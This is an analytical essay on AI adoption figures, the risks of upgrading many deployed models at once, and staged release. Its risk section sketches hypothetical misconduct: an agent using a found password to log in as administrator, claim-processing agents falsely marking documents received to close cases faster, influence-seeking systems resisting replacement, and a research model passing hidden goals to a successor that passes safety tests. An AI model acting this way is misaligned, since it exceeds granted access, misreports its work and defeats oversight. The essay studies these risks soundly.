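The US Census Bureau runs the broadest regular survey of AI use by firms. Every two weeks it sends the survey to about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In September 2023, 3.7% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). By late 2025 the share was about 10%. The figure jumped to about 18% in November 2025, but only because the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI use in any business function.

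With the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Large firms use AI much more, at 40.7% of those with at least 250 employees in the October data that Willison charted. Use also varies by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported 39.7% for information companies in May and around 14% for retailers.

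Other counts are far higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and with payments data from Ramp, which provides company cards and spending software. Benaich invests in AI companies, but he warns that these counts measure different things.

| Count | Who and when | Firms using AI | Interest of whoever does the counting |
|---|---|---|---|
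| Census survey | US firms of all sizes, autumn 2026 | 24.6% | A statistics agency with no AI to sell |
| Ramp | US businesses in its payments data, September 2026 | 55.9% | Sells services to these businesses |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries, published in early 2026 | 69% | Researchers, many of them at central banks |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries, May and June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Sells advice, including on AI |

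More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and McKinsey counts an organisation as using AI if it does so regularly in even one function. Ramp counts a business if it pays any amount for an AI product during the month. Writers can easily leave out these qualifications when citing such figures. For example, FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, which is twice the share that told the Census Bureau they used it.

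The effect of a sudden upgrade depends more on how deeply people and firms use AI than on how many of them use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses to a longer set of Census questions from the winter of 2025–26. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those surveyed, so the results could be biased if using AI made firms more or less likely to reply. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and just 2% reported that it had reduced employment.

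The paper also reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. In some firms, workers used AI that the company had not formally adopted. An upgrade would reach these workers through their own accounts, and their employer might not know there was anything to review.

For its September 2025 Economic Index report, Anthropic had its model Claude sort a large sample of conversations by type. The share in which a user handed over a whole task, with little back-and-forth, grew from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77% of use followed a pattern of automation. Anthropic sells Claude, and its data cover only its own customers, many of whom are programmers. Handing over a task also differs from letting the AI act alone, because the customer can still check the result before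 using it.

### OpenAI's sevenfold gap

The best-known measure of the capability overhang comes from OpenAI's January 2026 report. It covers only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, among whom heavy users (those at the 95th percentile) used seven times as much reasoning as the median user. Heavy users used almost three times as much reasoning per message, so they probably also sent more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical Plus subscriber.

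Some people don't use AI features even when price and access are no obstacle. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

Across more than 70 countries, OpenAI also found that subscribers in leading countries used three times as much reasoning on average as those in lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. OpenAI notes that a $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually keen. The ranking therefore can't show that the average Pakistani uses AI more deeply than the average Dane.

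OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result. It released the report at an event alongside the World Economic Forum, with a post by George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs its programme for governments. The post, *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), presents the gap as a reason for countries to work with the company. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that more reasoning doesn't make someone more productive, and that people who never use data analysis may have no data to analyse.

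Both objections are fair, and they limit what we can infer from the sevenfold figure about a sudden upgrade. The median subscriber may have no task for a model that can work for weeks. But OpenAI's settings also affect the amount of reasoning, so the company can change the measure without users changing their habits, and it did something similar in August 2025.

### The GPT-5 launch

Until that month, ChatGPT users chose a model from a list. The list had grown so long that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Subscribers who wanted a reasoning model had to know which names referred to one.

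On 7 August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default, with a router that decided when to use reasoning. The router broke on the first day, which according to Altman made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" until engineers fixed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) reports that traffic through OpenAI's programming interface roughly doubled within 24 hours, so other companies' programmers were quick to try the new model. By 9 August every free, Plus, Pro and Team user had GPT-5.

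A day later, Altman published figures on the use of reasoning in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. The share of Plus subscribers using it daily had more than tripled, to 24%, and the share of free users had risen from almost nothing to 7%. The default increased use this much in three days, probably faster than an advertising campaign or training course could have, because users didn't have to notice or try anything.

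This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on a sudden upgrade, but it has no control group and OpenAI changed several things at once. Fortune (2025) reported that free users were getting access to a reasoning model for the first time. If so, much of their increase came from access rather than the router, though a starting figure above zero suggests that a few already had some access. The increase among Plus subscribers is better evidence because they already had reasoning models. But OpenAI had doubled their usage limits for the weekend, and people try new features out of curiosity in launch week. Altman also had a strong incentive to publish a flattering number during a bad week.

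The week went badly because OpenAI had taken the older models away. Some people had used GPT-4o as a therapist, friend or romantic partner, and they wanted it back. Others found the new answers worse or disliked having the system choose a model for them. By 8 August, Altman had promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that on 12 August the company restored GPT-4o to the menu for all paying users and let them choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5. They also show that it made GPT-5's personality warmer three days later.

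OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative writing, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This suggests that most people stay with the default, including some who were angry about it. But the figure doesn't measure how many people minded losing GPT-4o in August, since free users never got it back and newer models had become friendlier in the meantime.

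On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching free users to reasoning automatically, so they had to select it from a menu again. The company cited user choice, though reasoning also costs more to provide. A month later it shortened the standard reasoning time for subscribers because, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, they preferred faster answers. A developer can therefore give people a new ability in days and find within months that many don't want to wait for it.

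The launch changed the answers people got much more than it changed what they did. Someone who asked about a rash on 6 August could ask the same question on 8 August and get a more carefully reasoned reply. Altman's figures don't show that anyone redesigned a job or let ChatGPT act on its own. The people who protested could name what they had lost. If a fix made an assistant better at everything without changing its personality, users would have little reason to protest, and the developer would lose that early signal.

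### Delays that a fix can skip

An upgrade reaches people at very different stages, and the delays that remain depend on what they have already set up.

| How someone uses AI | Already in place | Still needed for the new ability to change anything |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a chat app an occasional question | An account | For better answers, nothing if the default changes. For new kinds of work, all four delays |
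| Uses an assistant connected to email and files | An account and integrations | Noticing, trying, some redesign and permission |
| Runs an agent that asks before each action | An account, integrations and a redesigned job | Approval of each new action |
| Runs an agent that acts alone within limits | All of that, plus permission | Nothing, as long as the work stays within the limits |

The last row no longer describes something rare that only programmers use. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. The owner gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it can do on its own. The same day, OpenAI began letting a change in a connected app start an automated task, without a person having to ask. If OpenAI improved the model behind the dots, each one could carry on with the same goal, apps and permissions.

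The group is still small. OpenAI began with some subscribers to its more expensive plans, and dots are off by default for large organisations. But a dot's owner doesn't have to repeat the slow steps for each new model. The model can even change partway through a conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing chats continued on its successors.

Permissions that carry over can also end up allowing more than their owner intended. Suppose the property manager lets her assistant spend up to $200 on a repair without asking. That limit was sensible for the old model, which was slow and needed help, so it handled one repair a day and could spend at most $200. If the upgraded model handles 40 repairs a day, the same limit lets it spend up to $8,000 a day, which she never decided to allow.

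Existing limits still restrict much of what an upgraded agent can do. An agent without access to the bank account can't pay a plumber, however clever it becomes, and an agent whose only job is to sort invoices will probably keep sorting them. The fix lets an agent do more through the connections it already has, but each new connection still requires the same slow steps as before.

Some companies also control which model they use. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol for its work and coding agents in September 2026, administrators at large organisations could decide whether to enable it. A company that makes this decision carefully brings back the permission delay that the upgrade would otherwise have skipped, and has to run the older model for a few weeks while its competitors use the new one.

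## How a simultaneous upgrade could cause large-scale harm

If a billion people get an upgrade in the same week, it will go wrong for some of them. Most of these failures will be ordinary, such as a bill sent to the wrong customer. Whether a failure is a serious accident or a catastrophe depends partly on how many people or systems it harms and how much of the harm is irreversible. It also depends on whether the failure destroys the people, tools and institutions that would otherwise repair the damage.

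If an upgraded payroll assistant paid two million people twice, the accident would be expensive, but the banks could take the money back. An agent that deletes a small clinic's only copy of its patient records does permanent damage, but to few people. The payroll error would be much more dangerous if the banks' correction software ran on the same faulty model and the staff who used to reverse payments by hand had left. New errors could then pile up faster than anyone could fix the old ones.

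A sudden upgrade could cause harm on this scale in at least five ways. Each needs several things to go wrong in a row, so its likelihood depends heavily on the step least likely to happen.

### One flaw in many systems

A correlated failure is one in which many systems fail in the same way at the same time because they share a component. For an upgrade to cause one:

1. The fix has to add a flaw to the model or expose an old one.
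2. The flaw has to reach much of the installed base before anyone notices it.
3. Something has to trigger it in many places at about the same time.
4. The checks that should catch the errors have to fail too.

Suppose 1,000 firms each use an AI assistant that has a 1% chance of making a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about ten firms are affected each day, and the number rarely goes above 20. If all the assistants share one flaw with one trigger, they all fail together on about one day in 100 and don't fail on the other days. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, but nobody keeps enough repair staff to handle 1,000 at once.

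Researchers call this dependence on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any one firm using it alone. For example, employers that rank applicants with the same algorithm may all reject the same good candidate.

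Buying from several developers helps less than one might expect, because different developers' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. These were mostly exam questions, so the figure doesn't measure how often two firms' agents would fail together at work.

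Shared mistakes also weaken safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that several layers of protection help only to the extent that they don't fail together. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous errors, one error in 1,000 gets past all three when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same errors. If an upgrade introduced a new flaw, a firm whose agent and AI reviewer use the same floating alias would get it in both on the same day.

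The least likely step in this scenario is that the flaw causes failures everywhere at once, because people use the same model for very different things. A flaw in how it reads foreign dates would harm importers but not novelists. Importers would also encounter the flaw on different days, so the first few could warn the others. These differences in use offer much less protection if the flaw affects something nearly every agent does. For example, if the upgraded model obeyed instructions hidden in documents, an attacker who found the right wording could try it on every agent that reads email.

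The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a different trigger in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so brings them more of it. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could change their incentives. A few automated systems would fail and worsen the crisis, which would push more systems into conditions unlike those they were trained in. Christiano worries about reaching the point where "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

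By then people would depend on these systems too heavily to get rid of them. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, Christiano compares this to having handed the world's work to 100 billion employees. There would be no other way to get the work done, and most of the employees would not want to give it back. Systems that were merely unreliable could cause a similar cascade of failures, but they would not resist being replaced.

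Christiano thought that very fast progress made AI less likely to be in wide use before a catastrophe. A deployment overhang removes much of this trade-off between speed and wide use, because AI is already in wide use when the sudden progress comes. But people have handed far less over to AI than he imagines. AI agents were still rare in most business functions in 2025, so most firms could go back to doing the work themselves.

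### Access that was safe because the agent was weak

An accountancy firm gives its AI agent access to the whole shared drive, because sorting out who should see which folder would take a week. An old spreadsheet on the drive contains an administrator's password. The agent has read that file several times without using the password. After the upgrade, two days into a long job, the agent reaches a folder it can't open, so it finds the password and logs in as the administrator.

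The agent is only trying to finish its work, but it now has powers that nobody at the firm decided to give it. The firm had unknowingly been relying on the agent's lack of skill. The access had looked safe after two years without an incident, but the agent was running on the old model during those years.

This kind of carelessness is common enough that security agencies warn about it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its counterparts in four other countries. The agencies warn that firms give agents too broad access to data and tools, and that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. AI has also become good at finding what a firm has forgotten. The NCSC says a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes",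 according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC was warning about attackers, but a firm's own agent could find the same key.

Suppose a million agents each do ten jobs a day, and the old model uses a shortcut like the password in one job in a million. That makes ten incidents a day around the world, few enough for each firm to treat its own as a fluke. If the upgraded model uses one in one job in 10,000, there are 1,000 incidents a day, starting on the day of the upgrade.

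The least certain step in this scenario is that the agent would use its access in a way its owner would object to. A better model may also be better at recognising that finding a password in an old spreadsheet doesn't give it permission to use it. Firms can intervene at an earlier step by removing access the agent doesn't need, but they have to do this before the upgrade, when the extra access still looks harmless.

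Human review is a less reliable defence. The accountants' professional body ICAEW discusses a report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on an incident during a test in which agents had unrestricted access to the open internet. Human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage. ICAEW adds that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. That advice is harder to follow after a sudden upgrade, because a faster agent leaves its reviewers less time to check each action.

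Most of these incidents would be separate accidents at separate firms, which could recover one by one. The danger is greater where one agent has access to something that thousands of firms share, such as a cloud provider's control systems or the server that distributes updates for a popular program.

### Dangerous abilities in many hands

Suppose a fix makes a billion people's assistants very good at breaking into computers. If one user in 100,000 wants to do that, 10,000 would-be attackers get a capable assistant at once. They still have to get past the model's refusals or use an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. Then they have to turn a security flaw into a working attack and do serious damage before defenders patch it.

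Something similar happened more slowly in cybersecurity in autumn 2026, when many people gained tools over months instead of days. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin describes attackers combining scaffolds built for security testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. These scaffolds work faster than a person, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

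So a good scaffold and a cheap model can increase the number of attacks without introducing a new kind. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw. The scaffolds were also so noisy that they were easy to detect, though later ones may be stealthier. In early December the NCSC went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), writing that progress in the best models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

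#### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs much of the web. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let attackers run commands on a server without logging in. Researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before anyone could install a fix. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts, though Japanese banks had gone offline. A day later, dozens of experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug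 exploitation attempts grow*, that no attempt had succeeded. Most of the published attack code worked only in ideal lab conditions.

On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaws, but the mass exploitation many had feared had not happened (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). By 29 October the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, alleged that a Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) explains that the group needed a second flaw, in Linux, to gain full control.

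In this case, the AI was weakest at turning a known flaw into an attack that worked on real servers. Defenders can't count on that weakness in future, because an algorithmic fix could improve this skill. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that an open-weight model already has some of it.

#### Defenders get the same fix

Defenders would get the upgrade too, which could limit the harm. Pilz and colleagues argue that whoever has the best model could use it to find flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. Anthropic has been trying this since April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gives software companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software.

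Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for the open-source part of this work. Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after a piece of open-source software. On 2 November the figures were:

| Stage | Flaws | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 | 100% |
| Flaws that outside firms had checked | 6,376 | 17% |
| Flaws reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 | 13% |
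| Flaws that maintainers had fixed | 629 | 1.7% |

The outside firms judged 94% of the flaws they checked to be real, so false alarms don't explain most of the drop. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) named the number of people available to check the findings as the bottleneck. A model that found twice as many flaws would leave more of them waiting to be checked.

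VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. The same review counted 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the reported flaws, compared with 12% by Anthropic's count. VulnCheck also found that the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings in eight weeks but only 15 fixes.

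VulnCheck is a security vendor and a persistent critic of the project. Its count also misses some of the benefit because, as *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without reporting them to the ledger. Unfixed flaws also don't necessarily lead to attacks. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

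Defenders can also work much faster than these figures suggest. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in early November that Linux developers alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point experts had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws. This fits the agency's later report, which described attackers using old weaknesses.

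In the first weeks, the same model doesn't help attackers and defenders equally. An attacker needs only one hole that works, while defenders have to find the flaw, check it, write a fix and get users to install it, which can take weeks. Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. An attacking agent can fail a thousand times for a few dollars, but a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network may do as much harm as an intruder. Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough.

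Defenders may have the advantage in the longer run, because attackers can't exploit a flaw once everyone has patched it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how defenders could use AI to strengthen systems and detect threats better. A sudden upgrade is therefore most dangerous in the weeks or months before those defences are in place.

Software is also fairly favourable to defenders, because a company can send a patch around the world in a day and restore its files from a backup. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, even when defenders have better models. Making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than distributing a patch, and nobody can reverse the deaths that occur in the meantime.

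### Bad habits that spread between copies

If an AI system learned from use and its copies shared what they learned, one copy's bad habit could spread to all of them. For now, the main reason to doubt this scenario is that general-purpose assistants don't learn this way. But continual learning is the leading candidate for the algorithmic fix, so the upgrade itself could make them start.

Suppose 100,000 copies of an agent process insurance claims, and the developer rewards them for closing cases quickly. One copy discovers that it can close a case sooner by marking a missing document as received, and it saves this trick to its memory. If each affected copy passes the trick to two others a day, the number triples daily, so all 100,000 could have it in 11 days. If the developer instead merges all the copies' lessons into one main model overnight, every copy could have the trick the next morning.

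Merging might also dilute the trick, since it would be one lesson among 100,000. That protection fails if many copies find the same trick independently, which is likely when they share a model and a reward. It also fails if the developer selects the lessons with the best results, because the trick closes cases quickly and so would appear to work well. Christiano's argument about influence implies that behaviour that tends to get copied will become common unless something suppresses it, whether or not it is good for customers. An attacker could also plant a harmful lesson and let the learning system distribute it.

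This kind of sharing would remove some of the protection that comes from people using the same model in different ways. A habit that agents developed in insurance work could spread to agents that handle medical records or write software, turning a local error into a correlated failure.

However, shared learning also gives the developer a chance to intervene. If all lessons pass through one nightly update, the developer can test that update, hold it back, and send corrections the same way. If copies exchange lessons directly, there is no single place to check them. A bad lesson would be easier to find if it were stored as a readable note rather than as a change to the weights, though a note recommending a faster way to close cases might look like good advice.

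### The developer's own research gets the fix first

Developers usually use a new model themselves before their customers get it. This period lasts from Monday to Thursday in the opening scenario, and it lasted about four months for Anthropic's Mythos. If staff use the upgraded model for AI research during this period, any problem with it could affect the next model before customers get the upgraded one.

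Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully on its own.

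IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic was therefore judging its AI with another of its own models, which could share the same blind spots.

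Claude's ability may also have changed less than the jump from under 1% to 26% suggests. If many tasks were just below the level that counts as leading, a modest improvement would have moved them all past it. But a fix that let Claude work unattended for weeks could move many of the remaining tasks past that level too, well before the next yearly plan or safety review.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay from a blog on AI futures, argues that the decisive mistake could happen at this internal stage. An AI that does most of a company's research has a large influence on its successor's goals. If its goals are wrong, it could pass them on, and the successor might be good enough at appearing safe to pass testing. People would have lost control before public release, although the visible catastrophe would come after it. The essay illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario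 in which one AI builds a misaligned successor in 2027 and a descendant of that successor kills off humanity in 2030.

The least certain step in this scenario is the research model passing a bad goal to its successor without anyone noticing. The model would have to have such a goal and get it past the researchers, the tests and any other AI systems that check its work. Anthropic's figures don't show how likely this is, because a model can lead a task without choosing the next model's values.

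Keeping a model inside the company also has advantages. Criminals can't use it unless they steal the weights, and the developer can shut down every copy it controls. The essay accepts that an AI would need more ability to take over from inside a company than after a public release, and that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term. But it opposes delaying public release unless development also slows, mainly because a long internal stage leaves outsiders less time to study the model before its successor arrives.

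The larger danger from misuse and ordinary accidents begins when the public gets the fix, but the larger danger from an AI with the wrong goals may begin before that, when the only people who can notice are the ones using it to build the next model.

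## What staged release can catch

A developer can limit the damage from a bad upgrade by giving it to a few people first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. In the opening scenario, the developer switches on its fix for a billion people on a Thursday. With a staged release, it would upgrade 1% of them that day, start looking for problems, and upgrade the rest the following week. Delivery would take several days longer, but 99% of users would still have the old model when those checks began.

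### How software companies stage an update

Cloudflare (2026), whose network carries traffic for websites around the world, describes how it releases new software. The team behind an update first writes down which measurements would show that it has failed, how fast it should spread and what to do if something goes wrong. A team might decide, for example, that no more than one request in 1,000 may end in an error. The release then goes through these steps:

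1. Cloudflare's own employees use the new version.
2. A small percentage of customers get it, starting with those on the free plan.
3. The system waits and checks the measurements.
4. If the measurements are good, more customers get the update and the system waits again. If they are bad, it restores the old version without asking anyone and can alert an engineer.
5. The waiting and widening continue until every customer has the new version.

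Teams can choose longer waits, or stricter limits that cause more false alarms. A company that stages its releases can still release quickly. In one week in spring 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 staged releases of a single system, often beginning one before the previous one had finished.

The automatic stop saves the most time because the team has decided in advance when to withdraw an update, and making that decision may otherwise be the slowest part of the response. But the stop works only for harms that the team thought to measure. Bad tax advice from an AI model is harder to detect than a server crash, because the reply looks normal and produces no error for a program to count.

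### Changes that skipped the stages

Google also releases its software in stages, but on 12 June 2025 one unstaged change caused worldwide disruption to Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the outage. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a feature to the program that checks each request for permission and usage limits. The new code went out region by region, but the faulty part ran only when processing a certain kind of usage policy. No such policy existed yet, so the staged release never tested that part.

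On 12 June Google added a policy of that kind, with some fields blank by mistake. Google copied its policies to every region within seconds, and the program crashed in all of them. Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They needed 40 minutes to switch off the faulty code everywhere. One of the largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Google's status page depended on the same cloud, so customers waited about an hour for the first public notice.

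The new feature also had no feature flag, a switch that would have let Google turn it on for a few projects at a time, starting with its own. Google wrote that with a flag it would have caught the fault in staging, a statement that ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* also quotes. Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to copy global data in steps, with time between them to spot mistakes.

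Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 combined a staged change with an unstaged one. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually updating a database when the query that produced a file used to tell bots from people began to return duplicate rows. The duplicates pushed the file past a limit in the software that handles customers' traffic, and that software failed. Cloudflare sent a fresh copy of the file to its whole network every few minutes to keep up with new bots, so the mistake reached machines in hundreds of cities almost at once.

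Staging the database change made the fault harder to find. Only the updated part of the database produced bad files, so good and bad files alternated. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. An automated test had detected the problem within three minutes of the first errors, but engineers still took about three hours to get most traffic flowing and more than five and a half to restore everything.

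Cloudflare had a similar accident on 5 December. While hurrying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, it pushed a change to one of its security tools everywhere at once. For about 25 minutes, 28% of the applications behind its network stopped working. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike had also skipped stages when it released an update that crashed millions of Windows computers.

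Both of Cloudflare's bad changes were to settings or data, which it had never staged the way it staged software. By spring 2026 it had built a system that gives most changes to settings the same gradual rollout and automatic reversal. If its machines receive a file they can't read, they now keep using the last good one. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November mistake would affect only a small percentage of traffic. But the safety work has already caused one outage, on 20 February, which Cloudflare (2026) traces to a change meant to replace a risky manual step with a safe automatic one.

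An AI developer could make the mistake of staging new software but not changes to settings. It would probably stage new weights, because they look like new software. A longer limit on reasoning or a new standing instruction looks more like a setting, so the developer might release it to everyone at once, even though it might improve the model just as much as new weights would.

Google has already had an outage of this sort in its AI service. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, a changed setting in the safety filter behind all Gemini models overloaded the filter, and business customers got errors for nearly two hours. Automated monitoring raised the alarm after 17 minutes, and engineers restored the old setting. The fault affected Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 alike, so staying on an older version did not protect customers. This failure was obvious, but if the filter had started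 letting dangerous requests through, there might have been no errors.

Companies are also more tempted to skip stages when they are in a hurry, and AI is giving them more reasons to hurry. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes organisations causing glitches as they race to patch flaws that AI tools have found. One example is the US National Security Agency, whose internal network for classified information went down on 17 November. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that patches to fix the PHP flaws had left some systems unable to "come back up".

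Most of that month's other outages had no known link to AI, and the government said there was no sign that they were connected. But the trade-off behind the NSA's trouble is real. If an upgrade makes millions of assistants better at finding security flaws, each day a company spends staging a patch gives attackers another day to exploit the flaw. The upgrade would therefore increase both the need for staging and the risk of delaying a patch.

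### How many sessions it takes

Suppose an upgraded model causes a certain harm in a fraction p of sessions, where a session is one conversation or job. If sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no harm at all in n sessions is

(1 − p)^n

A developer that wants to be 95% sure of seeing the harm at least once needs this to be 5% or less. When p is small, the expression is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The developer therefore needs pn to be about 3:

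n ≈ 3/p

If a harm occurs in one session in 10 million, a developer needs about 30 million sessions to have a 95% chance of it occurring at least once. A developer whose users have a billion sessions a day would get 10 million a day by releasing the upgrade to 1% of them, so that stage would have to last three days. The developer should expect three harmful sessions in that time. If it instead upgraded everyone on the first day and reversed the upgrade after three days, it should expect 300.

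Staged release reduces harm because developers can't react instantly. If a developer could recognise the harm and reverse the upgrade instantly, a full release would do about as much damage as a staged one, because the developer would need the same 30 million sessions to see the problem. A full release would just reach that number sooner, in 43 minutes. But if it takes another two days to connect a complaint to the upgrade and restore the old model, the 1% stage adds about two harmful sessions in that time, while the full release adds about 200.

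| How often the harm occurs | Sessions needed to see it | Length of a 1% stage | Harmful sessions a day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 43 minutes | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 days | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 300 days | 1 |

A stage of a few days is therefore long enough to catch the harms that would affect the most people, but much too short to catch the rarest. A harm that happens once a day, as in the last row, matters little if it is a wrong invoice, but could be catastrophic if it is a session that helps somebody make a biological weapon. No developer is going to run a 300-day stage to find that session, so for harms like that developers have to rely on testing before release and on safeguards.

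By the same formula, if the developer sees no harmful sessions in 30 million, it can be 95% confident only that the harm occurs in fewer than one in 10 million sessions. That rate would still allow almost 100 harmful sessions a day once everyone has the upgrade.

Staged release also depends on somebody noticing the harm. If people report only one harmful session in ten, the three-day stage has to last 30 days. A model that learns from use poses a different problem because it may have a new version every day. A 1% stage then gathers only 10 million sessions on each version before the next one replaces it, which gives a 63% chance of revealing the harm. This is one reason to inspect such systems regularly and not just at release.

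#### Which 1%?

Cloudflare starts with free customers because an error does them less harm. The same choice could fail badly for an AI developer, because free users mostly chat, while many of the worst accidents would come from agents with access to money or computer systems.

Suppose agents that act alone account for one session in 1,000, and the upgrade makes one in 10,000 of their sessions harmful. Over all sessions, that is again one in 10 million. A stage made up only of these agents would need just 30,000 sessions to reveal the problem, while a stage made up of free chat users would never reveal it. The developer has a million agent sessions a day, so it could reach 30,000 in three days by upgrading 1% of its agents, or in about seven hours by upgrading 10%.

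The expected number of harmful sessions is three in either case, though a harmful agent session may do more damage than a harmful chat. A sensible developer would ask for volunteers from a variety of businesses, limit what the volunteers' agents can spend and keep backups. The variety matters because 30,000 sessions at one accountancy firm are little evidence of how agents would behave in hospitals.

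### What a small stage can't show

#### Harm that comes later

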